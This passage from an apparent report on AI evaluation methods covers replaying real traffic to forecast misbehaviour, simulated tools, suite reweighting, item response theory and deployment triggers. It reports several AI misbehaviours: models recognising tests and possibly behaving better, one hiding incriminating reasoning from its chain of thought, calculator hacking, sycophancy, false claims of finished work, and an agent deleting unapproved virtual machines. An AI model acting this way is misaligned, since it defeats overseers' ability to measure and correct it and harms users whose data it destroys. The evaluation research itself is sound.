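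Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but for only three of the other nine. Replay is still worth running, because a no-change forecast can't show that a new model will behave differently. When replay predicts only a small change, though, the old model's measured rate may be the better estimate.

A second preregistered test compared replay with the hard prompts and favoured replay (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers had found and corrected an error in the forecasts from the hard prompts, which raised the p-value from 0.006. They no longer treat this result as confirmatory.

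The audit for new faults has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in that traffic, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would find subtler faults.

### Where the errors came from

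A forecast can be wrong because customers ask for different things after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4.

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Replay of its own traffic, against its real answers | Environment fidelity: errors from the simulation |
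| Replay of GPT-5.2's traffic, against replay of its own | Prefix distribution: errors from the change in conversations |
| Replay of GPT-5.2's traffic, against its real answers | The full forecast error |

The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

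This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation but can't stop customers from changing what they ask. However, the result comes from successive versions of one large chat product, and the support assistant's mix of requests shifted much more. Suppose a new model passes 97% of billing, 92% of troubleshooting and 62% of contract questions. Replaying the old 60/30/10 traffic would forecast an 8% failure rate, but the model would fail on 15% of the new 40/30/30 traffic, so the change in traffic alone would make the failure rate almost 1.9 times the forecast. If the real rate were 18% because the real contract database sometimes fails to respond, the simulation error would add a further factor of 1.2, making the real rate 2.25 times the forecast. The two errors can also partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

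Weighting the replayed conversations by current task shares would remove the error from the task mix in this example, but it can't supply conversations that have never taken place. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new version of the support assistant could sign contract amendments, customers would start asking it to, and the team couldn't learn from old conversations how it handles those requests. The team would need the kind of out-of-distribution test set it builds for tasks not yet in the logs.

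### Comparing one simulation with another

A team can replay the same conversations through the old model and the new one and compare the results. If the simulation biases both models' results in the same way, much of that bias cancels out in the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, uses this comparison for its forecasts.

Applying the percentage change seen in replay to the old model's real rate can improve the forecast. In replay, the harassment rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so the adjusted forecast for GPT-5.4 is 54.4. The real rate was 63.4, so the adjustment reduces the error from 1.7× to 1.2×. For sexual content, though, it would have increased the error from 1.2× to about 1.35×.

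Comparing the models on the same conversations also reduces sampling noise. Suppose the support assistant's team replays 1,000 requests. Both models fail 10% of them, only the old model fails another 7%, and only the new model fails another 5%. The new model's failure rate is two percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.1 points. With separate samples of 1,000 requests for each model, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

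The simulation has improved since the first study. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the pipeline experimental and warned of significant biases in some estimates. By July, when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.5 itself, the median error was 1.2× for harmful content and 1.5× for misconduct. But OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the graders and settings it used for its forecasts until it has checked those forecasts against real traffic.

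### A long or a recent sampling window

A long sampling window covers more of the yearly cycle and more unusual requests, while a short, recent one better matches what customers will ask after the release. Williams and colleagues chose long windows but later concluded that recent traffic might have been better. For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations from 11 December to 31 January and checked the forecasts against traffic from 12 to 26 March, which began nearly six weeks after the window closed.

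They also found that, for the typical misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between successive models, although the largest changes came with a new model. OpenAI updated its system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not explain all of the variation.

Replaying only very recent traffic can mislead the support assistant's team if the release comes just before contract renewals. The team could replay the last few weeks, add contract conversations from the previous renewal period, and weight the combined set by the share of traffic it expects from each task.

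### Whether the model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. Replay should reduce this recognition, called evaluation awareness, because the model receives real conversations instead of invented scenarios.

Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of those from traditional evaluations. Obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py", seem to have made the traditional tests easy to recognize. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

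The close match between real and replayed conversations was to be expected, since everything before the last answer in a replayed conversation was real. The detector had also been told to look for tests, so its success doesn't show that a model would notice one unprompted. The researchers therefore examined the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 27% of tests for scheming.

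Replays of longer agent tasks have been less convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so 0.76% isn't a clean baseline, but a twelvefold difference suggests that Astra often noticed something artificial. However, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading or monitoring, a related measure, was almost equally common in real and replayed traffic.

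Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra's awareness of being tested makes it hard to tell whether the model is safe or behaved well only because it detected the test. In the replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so the awareness that Astra wrote down doesn't explain its better score. But Astra may also have recognised tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

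### Simulating tools for agents

A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times during one task. To replay the task, a team needs a response to each action. The team can't safely get these responses by connecting the new model to live systems, because the model might delete data or leak secrets, which are harms the replay should reveal before release.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 as the simulator. To make its responses realistic, the simulator had four aids:

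- The original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model took the same action, including any temporary failures.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands.
- A searchable collection of tool responses from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services.

The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 the real and the simulated ending of each session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, where 50% would mean that the two were indistinguishable. The researchers had tuned the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In the later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and picked the simulated ending about 42% of the time.

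Replayed coding tasks have produced at least one useful warning. They suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that were seriously unwanted more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. In one case, a user had allowed the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it wiped three others without asking.

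Simpler simulated tools can be enough for customer service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its support agents before release. Tools that change something, such as an account record, return artificial responses in the correct format, while tools that only look things up can stay live. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the software that interprets tool calls. They can't show whether the real back-end systems work, how fast those systems respond, or what lasting changes an action makes. If the support assistant can change a customer's address, its team should test that function separately on dummy accounts.

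### Public conversations as a substitute

An outside evaluator, such as a university or a government institute, can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried public conversations from WildChat, which LENS also used. They replayed 100,000 of them through each of three models and compared the resulting misbehavior rates with the real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

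Replaying public conversations from 2023 and 2024 works surprisingly well. Outsiders can use them to identify a chat model's more common faults and roughly estimate their rates, but a particular estimate can be far off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison of estimated and real rates to five models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An evaluator who finds ten harmful answers per 100,000 should therefore not rule out a real rate of one or 100 per 100,000.

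WildChat is a much weaker guide to how agents behave. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. That is plausible, because it is hard to tell whether a model is hiding its doubts when you can't see its reasoning.

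They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also covered 11 of these models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Petri looks for high-stakes misbehaviour in artificial conversations, so the agreement may mean both methods mostly measure general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Nobody has yet checked the WildChat results for the other developers against their private traffic, and those developers could help by publishing the comparison.

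A company that rents a model has an advantage over most outside evaluators because it has its own logs. If its customers' agreements allow it, the support assistant's team can replay real support conversations instead of WildChat.

### Why rare failures escape

A replay can find only failures that occur in the conversations it samples. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

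Unknown failures must be even more common for a search to find them reliably. Williams and colleagues put the lowest detectable rate for a new kind of misbehaviour at roughly 0.003%, or about 20 examples in about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, but calculator hacking alone can't establish this.

They suggest stratified sampling as a remedy for future versions. The team replays more conversations of the kinds most likely to go wrong, then weights each kind's failure rate by its share of real traffic.

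Suppose the support assistant's team searches a million old requests for the medical-alarm cancellations described earlier, finds about 100, and replays all of them with 1,000 ordinary requests. If the new model mishandles 20 of the 100, such failures will occur about once in 50,000 requests. Replaying 1,100 randomly chosen requests instead would have only about a 2% chance of producing at least one such failure.

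This works only for dangers the team knows how to search for. If the model made no dangerous mistakes in the 1,000 ordinary requests, the true rate among such requests could be as high as one in 330, about 150 times the rate of the alarm failures. A larger replay would lower that limit, but it would not reveal failures that depend on a tool customers don't have yet. For those, Williams and colleagues recommend other tests aimed at rare and severe risks.

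## Expanding a suite while keeping scores comparable

A team could add items from OOD sets, refreshes and replays to its main suite. Each addition changes what the overall score measures, so the team needs a reason for it and a way to compare scores from before and after.

| Situation | Change to the suite | Effect on old scores |
|---|---|---|
| The mix has moved, and every task has enough items | Reweight the items | The team can recalculate them if it stored the result for each item |
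| One task's score is too noisy for its new share of traffic | Add items for that task | Old models have to answer the new items |
| A new task reaches the threshold the team chose for it | Add a task type | They leave out work that the new score includes |
| An item is wrong, leaked or obsolete | Correct or retire it | The team can recalculate them without it |

### How many items to add

After reweighting to the new 40/30/30 mix, the support assistant's pass rate was 83%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Most of that error came from the 30 contract items. If the team increases the contract items to 150 and changes nothing else, the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

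Beyond 150, contract items lose their advantage. The next item would reduce the error slightly more if it went to troubleshooting, which still has only 90. The general rule, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation, is to make the number of items for each task proportional to

wₖ σₖ, where σₖ = √(sₖ(1 − sₖ)).

As before, wₖ is the task's share of traffic, sₖ is its pass rate, and σₖ measures how much results vary from item to item. The products wₖσₖ for billing, troubleshooting and contracts are 0.087, 0.090 and 0.147. The best split of only 300 items is proportional to these products, which gives about 81 items to billing, 83 to troubleshooting and 136 to contracts.

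| Billing, troubleshooting and contract items | Total | Standard error under the new mix |
|---|---|---|
| 180/90/30 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 120/90/90 | 300 | 2.0 points |
| 81/83/136 | 300 | 1.9 points |
| 180/90/150 | 420 | 1.7 points |

Matching the traffic's proportions gets most of the benefit, so small errors in the pass rates a team puts into the formula matter little. If the true contract pass rate were 75% instead of 60%, the best number of contract items would fall only from 136 to about 127. The 81/83/136 split also works well if customers return to the old 60/30/10 mix, where its standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the original suite.

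If a contract item takes a lawyer four times as long to write and check as other items, the team should divide the product for contracts by √4 and write relatively fewer contract items. If the company also must decide whether the assistant should answer contract questions at all, it needs a precise score for contracts alone. The standard error of that score falls from 8.9 points with 30 items to 4.0 with 150.

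To get from 180/90/30 to 81/83/136, the team has to drop 99 billing items and seven troubleshooting items. It should choose them at random to avoid biasing the score.

### Adding a task type

Suppose requests to draft contract amendments reach 10% of traffic, and the assistant passes 60% of them. With four task types and 300 items, the same rule gives amendments about 43 items. The overall score then drops because it now includes a task that the assistant does poorly and that wasn't tested before.

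New weights or task types can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rival model passes 93% of billing, 88% of troubleshooting and 70% of contract questions. Under the old mix it scores 89.2%, just behind the current assistant's 90%. Under the new mix it leads 84.6% to 83%, entirely because it does better on contract questions.

*Position* (Oh, 2026) examined how often rankings on ten public leaderboards depend on such details. For each pair of leading models, it checked whether the winner's margin was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether the winner did better on more than 60% of the tasks, and whether its lead would survive removing a fifth of them. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check. Adding tasks didn't help much. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as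 with all 57.

A company can defend its weights better than a public leaderboard can, because they come from its own traffic. The rival's lead depends on one task type, but that type makes up 30% of requests. The team should still publish the score for each task beside the total, so that a colleague who cares mostly about billing can see that the current assistant is better at it.

### A new kind of score for old conversations

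Sometimes a suite has many suitable conversations but no rule for scoring the fault that matters. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standing tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests covered questions about suicide and health. Results on both generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but had not yet added them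 to the release process.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to that process. It also said it would treat behavioural faults, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to keep expanding its evaluations to help find problems other than sycophancy.

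A change in use made the gap more serious. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before and had not made a primary focus. The change in use didn't cause the fault, which OpenAI, in its early assessment, attributed to a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A suite that exactly matched the new mix of conversations would still have missed the problem if its graders had checked only accuracy and helpfulness.

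These statements describe what OpenAI intended within days of the rollback, so they aren't evidence that the new tests worked. A good way to check a new test after a rollback is to run it on both the faulty version and the restored one. If the scores hardly differ, the test isn't useful for catching the fault. The support assistant's team could likewise check a new score for false refund promises, for example, by grading saved answers from a version that customers complained about.

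### Numbered versions and anchor items

Every published score should include the suite's version number. The team can raise the first number when task types, weights or scoring rules change, and the second when it only adds, corrects or removes items. For each version, the team stores the items, the weights, the grader and its instructions, and the settings used to run the model. It also stores every model's answer to every item so that it can recalculate old scores.

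When a new version comes out, the team should run the current model on it before changing anything else. Suppose the assistant passes 66 of the 120 new contract items, which brings its contract pass rate to 56%. The team can then introduce the changes one at a time:

| Items | Weights | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60/30/10 | 90.0% |
| Version 1 | 40/30/30 | 83.0% |
| Version 1 plus 120 contract items | 40/30/30 | 81.8% |
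| The same, plus amendments | 36/27/27/10 | 79.6% |

The model is the same in all four rows. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would conclude that it got ten points worse. Customers did feel the seven-point fall in the second row, because they now ask harder questions. The 1.2 points in the third row correct an estimate based on 30 items, and the last 2.2 points come from work that the old score didn't include.

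Anchor items stay exactly the same from one version of the suite to the next. A model tested only on the new version can still be compared with an older model by their results on these items. The anchors should cover every task type and a range of difficulty, and they should not be reworded, because even a clearer wording makes an item easier.

### Linking versions with item response theory

Often the old model is no longer available, because its provider has withdrawn it. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, can estimate how it would have done on the new items. The simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each model j an ability αⱼ and each item i a difficulty θᵢ:

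ln(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − θᵢ

where p is the probability that the model passes the item. Only the difference between ability and difficulty counts, so the zero point is arbitrary. If a team fitted two versions separately, it could not compare the abilities. The anchors fix this because their difficulties have to be the same in both.

Suppose the old assistant passed 60% of the 30 original contract items and then disappeared. Its replacement passes 70% of the same 30 items but only 50% of 120 new ones, which makes 54% of all 150. On raw scores, the contract pass rate has fallen from 60% to 54%. To link the versions, assume for simplicity that the items within each group are equally hard:

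1. Set the difficulty of the anchors to 0. The old model's ability is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the new model's is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.
2. The new model passes half of the new items, so their difficulty equals its ability, 0.85.
3. For the old model on a new item, the formula gives 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which is a pass rate of 39%.
4. The old model would therefore have passed about 43% of all 150 items, so the replacement's 54% is an improvement of 11 points.

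The conclusion has reversed, but the reversal depends on three extra passes among the anchors. The 95% interval for the old model's pass rate on the new items runs from about 17% to 67%. With 150 anchors, it would still run from about 26% to 54%. If the team had run the old model on the 120 new items before the provider withdrew it, the margin would have been about nine points either way. Linking is a fallback for models that nobody can run any more. A company that hears its provider is about to withdraw a model should first run that model on any half-finished new items.

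The link also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. A replacement model that has improved on notice periods but not on liability clauses breaks that assumption, so it's safer to link each task type separately. Leaked anchors do more damage. A model that has memorised them looks more able than it is, which makes the new items look harder than they are and the improvement look bigger than it is.

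Linking works better with results from many models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a fuller version of the method to results from 26 models on 228 software tasks from METR, the evaluation organisation. Their version lets related tasks share part of their difficulty, and lets repeated attempts by one model at one task be more alike than ability and difficulty alone would predict.

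### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

METR bases its scale on the time a skilled person needs for each task, which doesn't depend on what else is in the suite. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. If h is the horizon and t the task's length, METR models the log-odds of success as β(ln h − ln t), where β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch formula, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. In principle, METR could replace every task and keep the same scale, because task length would still be measured in human working time.

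In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to the suite and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also altered 53 existing tasks, leaving 102 unchanged tasks that could serve as anchors. At the same time, it switched to different software for running the tests.

METR then reran only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed a lot of adaptation, or had never been near the frontier. The estimates for early models fell, and those for recent models rose.

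| Model | Old estimate, minutes | New estimate, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Together these changes made progress look faster. Horizons since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and many of the tasks were the same.

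To find out how much the software mattered, METR ran some models on both suites with both systems. The horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks, but the software made very little difference on the new tasks. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Any team that has to change its software and tasks together can copy this design with only a handful of models.

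Adding long tasks narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the scale. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a model can go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

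In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the new suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20% although no task had changed. A suite's version number therefore needs to cover the statistical model as well as the tasks.

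Small choices matter a great deal near the top of a suite. METR (2026) altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR next expanded the suite on 20 November 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue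 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task is to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff did not judge any of the results useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but people have to grade them.

### Replacing questions or refreshing answers

Some benchmarks change continually instead of in occasional large steps. LiveBench, a general test for language models, periodically adds questions from recent sources so that models can't have seen them in training. Suppose a suite replaces a sixth of its items every month, starting with the oldest. Consecutive months share five-sixths of their items, which gives plenty of anchors, but months that are six apart share none. The team can still compare one January with the next by linking each month to the following one. If each link has a standard error of one point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the year-long comparison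 is about 3.5 points. A permanent core of anchors would avoid the chain, but items are more likely to leak the longer they stay in use.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same questions and refreshes the answers. The benchmark tests whether models can find current financial facts on the web. Each question refers to time only in relative terms, such as a share's latest closing price, and comes with a small program that looks up the answer in a professional database. A daily job reruns the programs and saves the answers with the date. Over three days in September 2026, the correct answer changed for 76 of 109 questions. A model that repeated the previous day's answers would have failed about 60% of them.

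Because the questions stay the same, the researchers can follow each one over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly both on 14 September and two days later, but it got 11 of the earlier successes wrong the second time and 11 of the earlier failures right. With 22 results changed, the difference between the two days has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the model's accuracy could have risen or fallen by several points even though the totals match.

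The changing answers do not explain all of the turnover. On the 29 questions whose answer was the same on both dates, the three tracked models together lost 14 successes and gained none. That looks like more than chance, and a change in the search results is one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per date, so they cannot separate such effects from a model's ordinary inconsistency. A team that wants to interpret individual changes should run each item several times.

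The support assistant's suite could use both methods. An item about the notice period can look up its answer in the company's contract database, so it stays valid when the policy changes and remains an anchor. The team still has to add items about a new product, because a lookup can't produce new questions.

### When items should go

Evaluators should immediately remove any item that is wrong or that a model can cheat on. Most of the tasks that METR changed or removed in January had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to get the reward without doing the work. Evaluators should also remove leaked items, even if models still get different scores on them, because the differences may reflect memorization. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason.

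It's harder to decide what to do with sound items that have become easy. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. They call it stagnation when the best models all have similar low scores, and scores may differ again in a later generation of models. So contract questions on which every candidate scores about 60% are worth keeping.

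Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks studied were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so that finding is weak.

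The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as though a test had only √n items. If five models score between 91% and 94% on a suite of 300 items, for example, the index is 0.89, which they class as high saturation, but using the true number of items lowers it to 0.14, which they class as low. When they used the true number of items for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same class. A team should use the true number of items when it decides whether its own suite can still separate two models.

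A saturated item may also still help to measure accuracy. In a LiveSearch pilot with 86 questions, all 11 models solved the same 41 questions and failed the same ten, so only 35 helped to tell the models apart. Someone who only wants a ranking can drop the other 51. But a model that answers 20 of the 35 correctly scores 71% on the whole set and 57% on the 35, and only the first figure estimates how often it would be right on questions like the original 86.

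The support assistant's suite will contain many billing items that every candidate passes. To save money, the team can run a random quarter of these items at each release and give that quarter the weight of the whole group. If failures appear, the team should go back to running all of them. If a task disappears from the traffic, its weight falls to zero, but its items are worth keeping because they cost almost nothing to store and the task may come back, as coursework does after the school holidays.

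## Changing what the system is allowed to do

An improved test suite can show that the support assistant gets too many contract questions wrong, but customers will keep receiving wrong answers until the company changes the model or the deployment scope (the tasks, users, settings and degree of autonomy it has approved). Improving the model could take months, but the company can change the scope the same day.

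Suppose the company requires a pass rate of at least 85% on any task that the assistant handles alone. The assistant passes 90 of the suite's 150 contract items, or 60%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. Even the top of that range is far below 85%, so the company sends contract questions to people. The assistant now handles the other 70% of requests and passes 65 of every 70, or 92.9%. Its failures fall from 17 to 5 per 100 customer requests.

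The score rose from 83% because staff took over the hardest questions, not because the model improved. The dashboard should therefore show the share of traffic the model handles beside its pass rate.

The original 30 contract items would have been enough for this decision, because 18 passes out of 30 gives an interval of 42% to 75%, which is entirely below the 85% limit. Extra items matter more when a pass rate is close to the limit. The assistant passes 81 of 90 troubleshooting items (90%), but the interval of about 82% to 95% includes the limit. At the same pass rate, the team would need about 200 items to put the whole interval above it.

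### Four responses to a harmful shift

| Response | What happens to contract questions | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The assistant still answers them, and staff grade more of its answers | The drop is small or uncertain, and mistakes are cheap |
| Add human review | The assistant drafts each answer, and a person approves it | Checking a draft is much quicker than writing an answer |
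| Narrow the task | People answer some or all of them | The system can recognise the requests that go wrong |
| Withdraw | People answer everything, because the assistant is offline | Mistakes are severe, or nobody can tell where they occur |

Human review works only if the reviewers notice mistakes. To raise the contract pass rate from 60% to 85%, they would have to catch and correct 25 of every 40 wrong answers. People who rely on a machine may check less carefully. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a computer aid for reading mammograms that made radiologists worse at detecting disease. The support team could occasionally insert known mistakes into the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

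The company could keep more of the assistant's work by narrowing its task less. In an earlier example, the assistant passed 75% of questions about notice periods and 30% of those about liability clauses. Both are below the required 85%, so the company has no reason to treat the two topics differently yet. If a later model passed 95% of notice-period questions, the company could return those to the assistant and leave liability clauses with staff.

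Withdrawing the assistant from a task requires a fallback. If staff can't handle all of the billing questions on top of their existing work, customers will wait in a queue, which may be worse for them than an assistant that answers 95% of those questions correctly.

### What false and late alarms cost

The company can compare these responses by their expected loss. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, define this as

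L = Σ pᵢ Cᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of an outcome and Cᵢ is its cost.

Suppose either staff or an AI assistant can answer customers' questions about contracts. A staff answer costs $6 and is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong answer costs the company an average of $60 in refunds and further calls. The expected cost of a staff answer is therefore $6 + 0.05 × $60 = $9. Ignoring the small cost of running the assistant, its answers also cost $9 each on average when 15% are wrong, so the break-even pass rate is 85%.

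| Mistake | Assistant's cost per question | Staff cost per question | Avoidable loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late alarm: the pass rate is 60%, but the assistant keeps answering | $24 | $9 | $4,500 |
| False alarm: the pass rate is 90%, but people answer | $6 | $9 | $900 |

An alarm that comes 30 days late costs $135,000, while a false alarm that the company reverses after a week costs $6,300. If 60% and 90% were the only possibilities, the company should hand contract questions to people as soon as it thinks the lower figure has more than a one in six chance of being right, rather than wait for 95% confidence.

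Staff also stop taking alarms seriously when too many are false. Averages can hide rare disasters, such as cutting off a medical alarm. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. They recommend combining failure rates with the severity of the failure and how often the situation occurs in real use. They estimate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed.

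### Should triggers be fixed in advance?

A trigger links a measurement to an action. The support assistant's team might write these down before looking at any new results:

| Trigger | Immediate step |
|---|---|
| Contract questions exceed 13% of traffic | Staff grade 200 more contract answers within a week |
| The whole interval for a task's pass rate is below 85% | People take over the task that day |
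| The interval includes 85% | The assistant continues while the team adds test items |
| The assistant cancels a line that a medical alarm needs | The company removes its ability to cancel lines |
| A new task reaches its traffic threshold untested | People handle the task until the team has tested it |

The main argument for setting triggers early is that a team has reasons to be lenient later. It may have promised customers the feature, or have too few staff to take over the system's work. Agreeing on a limit in advance also avoids delay. At a 60% pass rate, 120 customers a day get wrong answers about contracts while managers debate whether 85% was the right requirement. The team can also run a trigger on past traffic to see how often it would have gone off.

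The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests two ways to choose limits. Evaluators can list failures, such as the medical-alarm cancellation, that are unacceptable however good the overall score is. Where no absolute limit makes sense, they can compare the system with its earlier versions, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems.

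Critics of fixed triggers can object that nobody can write a trigger for a problem they haven't imagined. A trigger with serious consequences also tempts people to manipulate the measurement, for example by moving difficult contract questions into the "other" category. And an alarm may come from a faulty grader or an ordinary weekly cycle, and then an automatic withdrawal would do more harm than the supposed shift.

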